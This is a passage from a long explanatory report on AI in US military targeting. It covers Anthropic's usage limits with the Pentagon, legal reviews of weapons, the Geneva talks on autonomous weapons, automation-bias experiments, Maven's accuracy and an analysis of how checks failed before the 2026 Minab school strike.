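The outcome suggests that one supplier can refuse to let its own product be used for a purpose but cannot stop the military from pursuing that purpose. OpenAI announced a Pentagon deal at about the time of the blacklisting, and Michael said that Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic. If all the leading companies had refused together, the military would have found it much harder to get around them, but a few firms would also have had the kind of power that Hegseth objected to.

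Anthropic would have struggled to enforce its terms even if the Pentagon had accepted them. Lin describes the usage policy as "a purely contractual limit", since the company could neither block a forbidden use nor see how the department used Claude. The national security version of Claude recorded a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic had no access to the scores. An inspector with the right clearance might be able to use those scores to find a breach, but Anthropic would probably have needed a leak to find one.

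An Anthropic executive once asked another Pentagon contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation. Amodei told the department that the company had no objection to that use, but Michael still listed the question among the reasons for treating Anthropic as a risk.

In June 2026 Amodei said that Anthropic did not know whether the military had used Claude in connection with the strike on a school in Minab, Iran, one of the worst strikes of the year. He added that such a use would not have broken the company's rules. There is no public case in which Anthropic's terms stopped a strike, and Amodei said in February that the company had never objected to a particular operation.

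### Legal reviews of new weapons

International law already requires many states to check whether new weapons are legal. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that expanded the Geneva Conventions, has more than 170 parties. Under its Article 36, a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, or a new "means or method of warfare", must determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances".

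Military lawyers usually carry out the review with help from engineers. They ask whether a treaty bans the weapon outright, whether the weapon causes needless suffering, and whether its users can direct it at a lawful target. For an autonomous weapon, the answer to the last question depends on test results and on where commanders mean to use it. Lawyers might approve a radar-hunting drone for use at sea but not over a city, and that limit depends on commanders knowing about it and following it.

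Only about twenty states are publicly known to have a regular procedure for these reviews. Others may do them without saying so, or buy weapons from a country that has already reviewed them, though buyers still have to check those weapons against their own obligations. Britain, China, Russia and Ukraine are parties to the protocol, but Israel and the United States are not. The United States has reviewed its weapons since the 1970s under its own policy, including the directive that NSPM-11 ordered the Pentagon to rewrite.

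Governments keep the results secret because Article 36 does not require them to publish, and because a thorough review describes how often a weapon misses, what confuses it and how an enemy might defeat it. The review may also contain a manufacturer's trade secrets and confidential legal advice. A government could publish the conditions of use without most of that detail, but few publish even a summary.

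Software updates complicate legal review because soldiers may use a different version from the one lawyers reviewed. If a review takes twelve weeks and engineers update the software every four, the approved version is three updates old when the lawyers sign. Reviewing only the important changes would save time, but they are hard to identify.

Suppose an update raises a drone's chance of recognising a tank from 90% to 95%, and its chance of mistaking a tractor for a tank from 1% to 3%. An engineer who tests it mainly on tanks would call this an improvement. In a farming district with 20 tanks and 400 tractors, the old version would target 18 tanks and 4 tractors, and the new one 19 tanks and 12 tractors. Tractors would rise from 18% to 39% of the drone's targets.

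Freezing the software solves part of the problem. Claude works this way on Pentagon systems, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. A deployed model does not change by itself, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each replacement before approving it. Lawyers could approve a weapon's software in the same way. A weapon that keeps learning in the field is much harder to approve, because the version that will be used in combat doesn't exist yet.

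States can also disagree about whether Article 36 covers software that only advises. A state could treat a program that ranks houses for bombing as a means or method of warfare and review it, or call it an office tool and skip the review.

Outsiders have very little chance of discovering a breach. No international body collects the reviews, and outsiders cannot tell a state that has done none from one that keeps them secret. Members of parliament can ask whether a review took place, and a court might demand to see it after a wrongful strike. But to show that troops broke a condition, an investigator would need both the secret review and the record of the attack.

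### The Geneva decision on autonomous weapons

A treaty could replace these private national judgments with a common rule. The main talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on particular weapons, including a ban on lasers designed to blind people. States have discussed autonomous weapons there since 2014. Decisions need consensus, so any of the convention's 128 parties can block them.

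Treaty supporters entered the November 2026 review conference with strong momentum. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, had proposed that states negotiate a draft protocol by 2028, with fifteen days of talks in each of the next two years. Seven countries from different regions wanted a draft even sooner, in 2027. On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution that *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) cites as evidence of broad support for international controls. Halfway through the conference, the Stop Killer Robots campaign counted 98 states in favour of binding rules (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

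On 21 November, the conference agreed only that a group of experts would continue working on the text of rules until 2028. It did not agree to negotiate a new protocol, and it left the experts to recommend whether the text should be legally binding, according to the Japanese news report *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (日本時事新聞, 2026). *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) also describes the result as minimal. The experts had had a mandate since late 2023 to draw up elements of a possible agreement, so the decision mainly gives them more time. The decision in 2028 will again require consensus, so the same states can reject whatever the experts recommend.

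JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the lack of a treaty mandate to American and Russian opposition. The United States has long preferred non-binding measures, and both countries have argued for years that existing humanitarian law covers these weapons. They also have more to lose from a treaty than most states, since the reluctant states are those that have the technology, according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026).

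Supporters of a new treaty argue that existing law lets each state decide how much human control is enough. The ICRC has called for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects users cannot predict, and for limits on where, when and against which targets armies may use the rest. Those rules would change what many armed forces may do, but even a binding treaty would change little if it required only "appropriate" human judgment.

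Supporters could also negotiate a treaty in a forum that does not require consensus, as states did in 1997 with the ban on anti-personnel mines. China, Russia and the United States never joined that treaty. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons would bind its members and might discourage their companies from building parts for such weapons, but the countries with the most advanced systems would probably not join.

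A breach would be harder to detect than with most banned weapons. An inspector can take a sample to test for chemical weapons, and a mine is recognizable when somebody digs it up, but a drone looks the same from outside whether a pilot or its software chose the target. The convention also has no inspectors of its own.

How easily outsiders could detect a violation therefore depends on what the rule forbids. If a treaty banned weapons that target people, engineers who recovered a drone could check whether its software was set to attack human figures, much as Ukrainian investigators examined the computer from the Russian drone in Zaporizhzhia. Breaking a rule that a person must supervise each attack would leave no such trace in the wreckage. Outsiders could check compliance only if armies had to keep sealed engagement records and let someone else open them.

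## Does a person who approves each target catch the machine's mistakes?

Even if an army could prove that a person approved every attack, the approval would protect civilians only if that person noticed when the software was wrong. In experiments, people often didn't notice. They did better when they could easily check the advice, and US Army cadets did better than civilians of the same age, but experienced radiologists still followed a lot of wrong advice.

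### What a reviewer needs

Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake. In an error of commission, a person follows a wrong recommendation, for instance by approving a strike on a home that the software has labelled a weapons store. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the software gave no alert. For instance, an officer might approve a strike on a real weapons store without looking for the family next door. The opposite failing, algorithm aversion, is rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine.

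A reviewer needs time, some evidence that doesn't come from the software, and the authority to refuse a target without being punished. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) similarly say in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that anyone overseeing an AI system must be able to recognise a problem and act on it. Otherwise, they warn, an organisation can create an "illusion of human control", in which a person is responsible for preventing harm but has no power to prevent it.

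None of the experiments below tested what happens when people are punished for refusing to approve a target. In war, a wrongful refusal is also more likely to be discovered than a wrongful approval. If an officer rejects a real rocket launcher, it may fire the next day and everyone will know, but if the officer approves a strike on a home and the force records it as a weapons store, nobody in the force may ever find out. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites research showing that people blame harmful actions more than harmful inaction. That should make refusing easier, but only if somebody discovers the wrongful strikes.

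### Following random advice

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) asked 135 people in a laboratory and 423 people online to play a drone operator. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight pictures of places for 0.65 seconds each, each marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One picture then came back without its symbol, and they had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random. They could change their answer, and then they decided whether to fire a missile. The researchers had reminded them that mistakes could kill children.

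| | Laboratory | Online |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that were correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed their answer when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Reversed their decision about killing when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Final answers that were correct when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

When the robot disagreed with people in the online group, their final answers were less accurate than chance. The robot's appearance made little difference. People still changed their answers 65.1% of the time when a plain machine gave its verdict in a text box, which is closer to real targeting software.

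Participants had only a faint memory to check the robot's advice against, and nobody told them how often the robot had been right. They were in a similar position to an officer who sees a name and a score but none of the intelligence behind them. The results are less relevant to an analyst who can replay the video. Holbrook and colleagues stress that their task does not resemble real military procedures and recommend repeating the work with trained people.

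Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, and gave them evidence they could check. (Horowitz is the former Pentagon official who handled the 2023 directive.) Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. Most then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, that was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer.

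People with the least background in AI changed their answer after AI advice about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. If soldiers behave the same way, a short introduction to AI could make them rely on it more, and only longer experience would make them more careful.

The curve is weaker evidence of automation bias than it looks, because some people who changed their answer were correcting a mistake. There were also few people at the expert end, since only 25 of the 9,000 answered both of the survey's factual questions about AI correctly.

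### Cadets and radiologists

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They looked at the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice.

The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of these trials, compared with 9.0% for the comparison group. Both percentages understate the problem, because the total includes trials in which the advice was right. The study's statistical model predicts that when the advice was wrong, cadets would follow it 8.3% of the time and the comparison group 18.2%.

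Cadets also changed their answer more often when told the adviser had been extensively tested (8.5% of the time) than when told its testing was unfinished (4.6%). The comparison group changed theirs at almost the same rate in both cases.

These results are much more encouraging than Holbrook's, and training may be part of the reason. But the researchers surveyed the cadets three years after the public, when AI was more familiar. The cadets were also better at the task, getting 77% of the practice rounds right, compared with 52% for the public. The statistical model adjusts for practice scores but not for the three-year gap between the surveys. And a cadet doing a 12-minute survey is not under the same pressure as an officer at the end of a night shift.

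Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, but this probably exaggerates their distrust. The cadets' figure is based on 516 trials, close to the total number of easier trials with AI advice expected for 236 cadets (236 × 5 × 4/9, or about 524). So the cadets' figure seems to include many trials in which their first answer was correct and matched the advice, so they had no reason to change it.

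The results for medical experts are worse. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they thought came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figure fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

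The radiologists had the image in front of them, so access to the evidence was not enough. The difference may be that a mammogram takes interpretation, whereas a cadet could match a wing to a picture in a guide. Telling from drone video whether someone is carrying a rifle or a hoe is more like reading a mammogram.

In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of military ethical decisions, participants often doubted that a computer could understand right and wrong, and none mentioned following its moral advice blindly. But targeting software mostly produces factual claims, such as that a building contains weapons, and people may be less suspicious of those than of moral advice.

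### How accurate is Maven?

Public figures for the accuracy of Project Maven are old and hard to compare. The software identified people, vehicles and types of building in drone video with about 80% accuracy a week after its first combat trials began in December 2017, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*. More than half of its detections were wrong during its early use in Somalia, according to Kraus (2026), *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of journalist Katrina Manson's history of the project.

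Both figures could be true of the same software, because it can find 80% of the vehicles in a video and still mark an even larger number of rocks as vehicles.

In the best-known comparison with people, made public in 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time in tests, while human analysts working with the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps managed 84%. The software has probably improved since then, but no newer comparison is publicly known. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which took over Maven's image-recognition work in 2023, says in *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* that Maven has "high accuracy". The Brennan Center, a policy institute, says many claims about the effectiveness of military AI remain untested.

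Even a correct detection can lead to a wrongful attack. During the US raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria in 2019, Maven detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Two men died and a third, Barakat, lost an arm, according to *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026). Barakat said they were driving home from work at an olive press. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

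If Barakat is right, Maven correctly detected a vehicle and people wrongly decided it was a threat. The detection would count as a success in a test of how well the software detects vehicles.

### Why faster proposals can mean more wrongful strikes

A simple formula gives the number of wrong targets that get through review:

wrong targets approved = N × p × (1 − c)

N is the number of proposed targets, p is the share of them that are wrong, and c is the share of the wrong ones that reviewers catch. For the table, we assume that reviewers approve every correct proposal.

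| | Proposals a day (N) | Wrong (p) | Caught (c) | Wrong targets approved | Share of approved targets that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow system | 100 | 10% | 60% | 4 | 4.3% |
| Faster, more accurate system | 1,000 | 5% | 60% | 20 | 2.1% |
| The same system with hurried reviewers | 1,000 | 5% | 30% | 35 | 3.6% |

The number of wrong targets rises to five times its original level in one of the faster cases and nearly nine times in the other, but a commander who looked only at the last column would think both were improvements. To keep wrong targets at four a day, reviewers of the faster system would have to catch 92% of the wrong proposals.

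Better software can also make reviewers less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors when a system is consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varies. If the share of proposals that are wrong falls from 10% to 5%, but the share of those errors that reviewers catch falls from 60% to 20%, then 4% of all proposals are still both wrong and approved.

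In the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, the day of the Minab school strike, American forces used the Maven Smart System to help hit more than 1,000 targets. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* calls this ten times what was possible before the system existed. According to Manson, large language models have since raised the number of targets Maven can process from about 1,000 to 5,000 a day. Manson told GZERO Media (2026) that the ability to cross-check is eroding.

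Some Army leaders want units to make 1,000 "high-quality decisions" an hour about which targets to choose or dismiss, according to the head of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (Breaking Defense, 2025). In exercises, about 20 people in the 18th Airborne Corps matched an Iraq war targeting cell of more than 2,000. If 20 people made 1,000 decisions an hour, each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's time. That is more than the 20 seconds some Israeli officers spent on Lavender's suggestions, but too little to check several sources. One American officer described agreeing with Maven's conclusions as "Accept. Accept. Accept.", according to Kraus.

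CSIS argues that the system can speed up decisions without making the analysis less rigorous. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, says that analysts used to spend about 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. If a force used the time it saved to check each target more carefully, c would rise. A faster force also doesn't have to strike more targets. A force that would hit 1,000 targets in ten days with or without the software will make fewer mistakes with it if the software is more accurate and the review is just as good.

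Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises Shabibi's figures for Somalia, which come from the monitoring group Airwars. In the two years before Maven arrived there in December 2017, Airwars documented 64 alleged US strikes and at least 25 civilian deaths. In the two years after, it documented 153 strikes and at least 79 deaths. At the earlier rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the larger number of strikes accounts for about 35 of the 54 extra deaths, and more deaths per strike account for the other 19.

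It is unclear whether Maven had much to do with this. Shabibi acknowledges other causes, including President Trump's 2017 decision to designate part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Strikes there had previously required near certainty. According to Kraus, special operations troops in Somalia at first found Maven useless and disconnected it.

### How to improve the check

In September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

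A reviewer could record a judgment before seeing the machine's advice. This is not enough by itself, because Holbrook's participants did it and most of them still switched to the robot's answer when it differed from their own. But a force could compare the first and final answers with what it later learns about the targets, to find out whether the software makes its analysts' judgments better or worse.

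Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people deliberate before they see the advice, or showing it only on request. They cite an experiment in which measures of this kind reduced overtrust, but the participants' task was planning healthy meals. In targeting, an analyst may be looking at a house only because the software proposed it, which already hints at the software's advice. A supervisor could remove the hint by mixing proposed houses with others the software did not propose, and hiding the labels and scores.

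**Planted false targets.** Airport security software inserts pictures of fake weapons into X-rays of bags to test screeners. A targeting cell could test its reviewers in a similar way by inserting proposals it knows are wrong. If reviewers caught 30 of 50 planted targets, c would be about 60%, with a margin of error of 14 percentage points. The fakes would have to resemble the software's real mistakes, since crude ones would make reviewers look better than they are. The system would also need a lock to prevent strikes on planted targets. The experiment with radiologists used a similar method and exposed a weakness that ordinary work might have hidden.

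**Limiting targets per hour** gives reviewers more time for each proposal. Suppose a commander cuts the hurried system in the table from 1,000 proposals a day to 300, and reviewers then catch 80% of the wrong ones. Only 3 wrong targets would get through each day instead of 35. But the force would also put off 665 correct targets, and some of those might be launchers about to fire. Exempting urgent threats would reduce that risk. Commanders can also raise a limit when it gets in the way, as the Israeli military did with its ceilings on civilian deaths.

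If two reviewers each catch 60% of wrong proposals independently, together they catch 84%, and 8 of 50 wrong proposals get through instead of 20. The second reviewer helps much less if both rely on the same information. Suppose 20 of the 50 come from an outdated file that both reviewers consult. The first reviewer catches the other 30, the second finds nothing new, and 20 still get through. The second reviewer should therefore use a different source and not know what the first one decided.

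Warning people that the software can be wrong is easy, but it may not reduce errors much. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* describes an experiment in which people classified patterns of dark and light cells. On the patterns for which a simulated AI gave wrong advice, people who had been warned made errors 32% of the time, compared with 35% for people who hadn't been warned and only 4% for people who got no AI advice. The warning helped more in a second phase, when the error rates were 15% with the warning and 24% without it.

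### People also make mistakes without machines

Supporters of military AI reply that people also kill civilians by mistake when they don't use software. During the American withdrawal from Kabul, a US drone strike that didn't involve Maven killed ten Afghan civilians. Kraus quotes a member of the Maven team who wrote that the civilians would have lived if the military had put AI on its drone camera feeds sooner. The Pentagon could test this claim by running the software on footage from that strike and other known mistakes.

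In the published tests, analysts scored 84% and Maven scored 60%. At least for the software of that time, these results contradict what another team member told Manson, that "the machine can't be worse than a human".

People can also go wrong by ignoring a machine, as the crew of the Vincennes did. The ship's Aegis system correctly showed the aircraft climbing, but the crew decided what kind of aircraft it was. Kahn and colleagues, who use the case as an example of algorithm aversion, therefore go too far when they write that Aegis had identified the aircraft as an airliner.

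Researchers would have to compare the same analysts with and without the software, on the same targets, to find out whether it helps. Most of the experiments above can't show this because the researchers gave people bad advice far more often than a good system would.

Software that is less accurate than an analyst can still be useful if it finds things the analyst misses. Kraus describes a raid in which Maven detected someone hiding in bushes whom no human screener had seen. Suppose an analyst identifies 84 of 100 objects correctly and the software identifies 60, including 10 that the analyst got wrong. The analyst would get 94 right by accepting the software's answer only for those 10, but only 60 by deferring to it every time they disagreed.

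## Why did the checks fail before the Minab school strike?

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, US Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, on a school day. The building had once been part of the naval base next door. The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that a preliminary military inquiry had traced the strike to outdated data that still listed the building as a military target. Many people had a chance to notice that the site had changed, and one analyst noticed about seven years before the strike.

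The missiles hit their intended target. YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes* (2026) summarises a report by the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran, a panel of independent experts. The first missile hit the school's lower floor, and the second hit the upper floor, where children had moved. The mission concluded that "the building of the school was the intended point of impact". The fault therefore lay in the choice of target, and testing the missiles would not have revealed it.

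Counts of the dead range from 156 to 182. Minab's prosecutor gave the lowest, listing 120 schoolchildren, 26 teachers, seven parents and a few others, according to Shalev (2026), in *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*. Shalev also reports an investigators' count of 157, including 123 children, and EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) attributes that total to the UN mission. In March, Iranian officials said at least 175 people had died. Iranian state media gave a figure of 168. AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026) reports this as the total, but Cohen's CNN report, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, gives it as the number of children and adds 14 adults, for a total of 182. The lower counts are more convincing because the prosecutor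 broke the total down by type of victim and the UN mission arrived at nearly the same number.

### An old label and a lost note

The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), a Pentagon intelligence service, keeps a database of thousands of possible targets. The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* explains that each site has a number and an agency responsible for updating its entry. One of the newspaper's sources thought either the DIA or the intelligence staff of US Central Command (CENTCOM), the headquarters running the war, was responsible for Minab. The division of work was probably unclear if someone who knows the process can't say which of the two it was.

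Satellite images show that a fence went up between the school and the base sometime between 2013 and 2016. The nearby watchtowers disappeared, three public entrances opened, and someone painted a sports field on the asphalt and coloured the walls blue and pink. CENTCOM received DIA data that still labelled the building military, and its officers used the data to create the coordinates for the strike.

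The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation. Its automated replacement is years late, and GAO criticised long-standing deficiencies in 2020. Iran's navy had also been a low priority for the DIA, so its analysts had little reason to keep looking at a small base in Minab.

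In 2019 an analyst noticed the changes at the site and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool. The tool had no link to the target database, so the note never reached commanders. Other staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody corrected its entry.

The Decoder also cites a New York Times report that the imagery used for the strike was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019. The Post found a play area in Google Earth imagery from as early as 2017, so even the old picture would have shown a school to anyone who studied it. Newer images alone might therefore not have saved the children if reviewers were only confirming that a building still stood at the listed coordinates.

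The no-strike list should have been a separate safeguard against the wrong label. In Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, military experts said the site would have been removed from the target list if anyone had identified it as a school. It is not publicly known whether the school was on the no-strike list. If it was, somebody failed to check the target list against it. More likely it was missing, since nothing suggests that anyone passed on the analyst's finding. In that case, both lists were wrong because that finding wasn't passed on.

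### The warnings that commanders bypassed

When the DIA's information is old, intelligence officers should confirm a target with newer imagery from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. The Pentagon's target-development platform also had alerts that prompted users to re-verify old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), which relays CNN's reporting. CNN's sources said that senior commanders bypassed such warnings and approved the strikes. Two of them said the reason was "expediency", in a rush to provide targets for the start of the war.

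As far as anyone has shown, these commanders knew the information was old but did not know that the building was a school. The UN mission still considered this worse than negligence. AsiaOne's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026) reports its finding that the United States acted recklessly and was "aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object". CNN's account supports that finding, because people who override a warning about old data have at least been told of the risk. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) had reached a milder conclusion in March, before the bypassed warnings became public, that the outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions.

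The mission also reported that the United States relied on intelligence placing a senior Iranian commander at the site. That intelligence does not appear in the leaked accounts of the military's inquiry. Both explanations could be true, since a tip about a commander might explain the timing of the attack, while the old label explains why the school was a target at all.

The building had been there for years, so planners had less reason to rush than if they had been acting on a sudden tip. Semafor describes the compound as a deliberate target, one that planners choose in advance, and says that human reviewers would have looked over targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. If an analyst needs 15 minutes to compare a site's label with a recent satellite image, checking the roughly 1,000 targets of the first day would take 250 hours, or a little over six hours each for 40 analysts.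 The Israeli military has said that the two countries spent "thousands of hours" identifying sites and building their lists.

CENTCOM could also have used target vetting, an optional review of the intelligence behind a target. It is unclear whether it did, though a former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping vetting on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led Project Maven in its early years, said there was no excuse for a command that failed to verify its intelligence.

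Legal advisers normally review each target next, and a three-star commander usually gives the final approval. The name of the person who approved this target is not public. A lawyer or general who saw only the file would have read that the target was a military building on a naval base, and would have had no obvious reason to refuse. CENTCOM's civilian harm team might have asked who used the building. But staff cuts had left the team with one person, and no civilian harm official reviewed the site, according to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a newsletter's account of a Bloomberg investigation.

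### Did AI contribute?

The school's military label in the database dated from the years when the building belonged to the base, so AI did not create it. Investigators looked into whether AI models or other data-processing software were to blame, but officials told The New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, which they described as a common human mistake. The newspaper cited a similar case from 1999, when an air strike hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. The CIA had relied on old maps, and military planners assumed that the agency had verified the site.

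By September, officials involved in the internal review were giving Bloomberg a fuller explanation, which according to Erfan included overreliance on AI, outdated intelligence and staff cuts. Maven had cut the time needed to build and vet target lists from hours to minutes. Some CENTCOM staff expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence about Minab, but it didn't. Erfan's headline that the Pentagon blames AI is an overstatement, since the Pentagon has published no conclusion and the officials described several causes.

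The two accounts are compatible. In March, officials explained where the wrong information came from, and the later account also explains why nobody caught it.

Maven's part in selecting the school is less certain. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg reported that Maven recommended the site as a target. The Washington Post says that the software suggested targets, supplied coordinates and ranked targets by importance. But the Post also quotes a former defence official who would be surprised if the site had not already been on a list. Maven may only have re-ranked an old entry. If so, an officer could easily have assumed that the new ranking meant the target had been checked recently.

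The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* makes the stronger claim that CENTCOM's preliminary assessment found the school on an "AI-generated target list" without adequate human supervision. The article cites the New York Times' account of the preliminary findings, but that account mentions no such list, so the claim needs better support before anyone relies on it.

Palantir, which makes Maven, told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, it added a function to Maven that rechecks the intelligence behind a target and flags problems that people missed. The company evidently thought this check was feasible, though that does not prove Maven should have had it in February. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the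 US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* argues that such systems can already flag old data and prompt further checks, and that failing to configure them properly would itself violate the duty to take precautions.

CNN's sources described warnings, while Bloomberg's described software that gave none. The two accounts could both be right if the warnings appeared in the databases but Maven did not repeat them. Staff who relied on Maven would then have seen no warning, and automation bias would have made them less likely to look elsewhere.

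A slower campaign might also have hit the school. The Revolutionary Guards' navy was a top target, so the Minab base could have been on a list of 100 first-day targets as well as on one of 1,000. But with only 100 targets, the same staff could have spent ten times as long on each. This fits the argument in Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) that AI can amplify failures it did not create. Commanders still decided how quickly to strike and whether to act on the warnings, so *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) is right to hold them responsible.

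### How the cause became public

The timeline below draws on The New York Times, Cohen and Shalev, Stewart and Ali's *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (2026), and Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 28 February | Missiles hit the school |
| 5 March | Reuters reports that an initial military inquiry points to US forces |
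| 7 March | President Trump says the strike "was done by Iran" |
| 8 March | Iran's Mehr news agency posts a video of a Tomahawk hitting the base next to the school |
| 11 March | The New York Times reports the preliminary finding about outdated data |
| April | The investigating general submits a first report to CENTCOM |
| 19 May | Admiral Brad Cooper, CENTCOM's commander, says the inquiry has "correlated" the strike with an American missile |
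| Early July | CNN reports that commanders bypassed warnings about old intelligence |
| 13 July | Democratic senators demand the findings within a week |
| 17 September | The UN mission publishes its report |
| 15 October | Bloomberg reports that the Pentagon will hold its report until after the 3 November elections |

Trump's accusation against Iran was weak from the start. Two days after making it, he told a reporter, "I just don't know enough about it", and wrongly suggested that Iran might have Tomahawks. Only the United States and a few of its allies, not including Israel, have them.

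Outsiders identified the attacker mainly from images. Satellite pictures showed precise damage to the school, dating from around the time of the attack on the base. Eight munitions experts told The Washington Post that the missile in the Mehr video appeared to be a Tomahawk, and the investigative group Bellingcat worked out where the video was filmed. The video shows a strike on the base, so it doesn't alone prove what hit the school, but organisations that specialise in identifying weapons confirmed for the UN mission that a Tomahawk had hit the school. In July, Trump conceded that old intelligence or an American mistake might have been responsible, but he also suggested, without evidence, that images of American missile fragments at the site could be "AI generated".

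Outsiders could not learn about the database label, the analyst's note or the bypassed warnings from images. Those became public because people with inside knowledge spoke to journalists, mostly anonymously. More than 120 Democratic members of Congress wrote to Hegseth about civilian casualties and AI, and about two dozen senators later asked for an unclassified account of what went wrong, but by July lawmakers had still not seen the inquiry's reports. The UN mission wrote to Washington three times and got no reply, according to Shalev.

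### Who is holding back the inquiry

The US military normally assesses an important strike in three stages. The first two establish basic facts, such as whether the weapon hit and damaged the intended target. Staff finished both within a week of the Minab strike, and the results indicated that the United States was responsible. In the third stage, DIA analysts usually study all the available intelligence in depth. As of early July, nobody had ordered that stage.

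A US official told CNN that a separate inquiry replaced the first review because the case needed an investigator independent of CENTCOM and the agencies involved in the strike. That is sensible, since the DIA had supplied the faulty data, but CNN's sources said both reviews could have gone ahead at once. One said the Pentagon was in "damage control" and wanted to avoid a repeat of 2025, when a third-stage DIA assessment contradicted Trump's claims about strikes on Iranian nuclear sites. The DIA's director later lost the job.

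The general who led the separate inquiry came from outside CENTCOM but submitted the first report to CENTCOM, which kept it. The official said the delay arose because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes. The database's history makes this plausible. On 19 June, KABC's *Pentagon Nears Completion of Investigation Into Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026) described the inquiry as in its final stages.

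By October, the official reason for withholding the report was much less convincing. According to Crust News, Bloomberg reported that the report had been nearly finished for months, and that Hegseth's advisers had told staff it would not be released until after the midterm elections at the earliest. A need for more investigation would not explain a release date tied to an election. The elections have passed, and as of early December there is no sign that the Pentagon has released the report.

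### When the error was missed and when it was hidden

The analyst recorded the changes, but the system failed to pass them on. The evidence does not suggest that anyone hid the problem before the strike. The commanders who ignored the warnings took a known risk, though they apparently did not know that the target was a school.

A US official told AP (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately after the strike that the school site had been hit. One of CNN's sources said that officials understood within days how the error had happened, because "it was obviously old info".

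It is reasonable for officials to stay silent for a few days while staff check the facts. But by 7 March, when Trump blamed Iran, the first two assessments already pointed to the United States or were about to. Trump may not have known this, so he may have been mistaken rather than lying. Hegseth was standing beside him at the time, and in the following days said only that the strike was under investigation.

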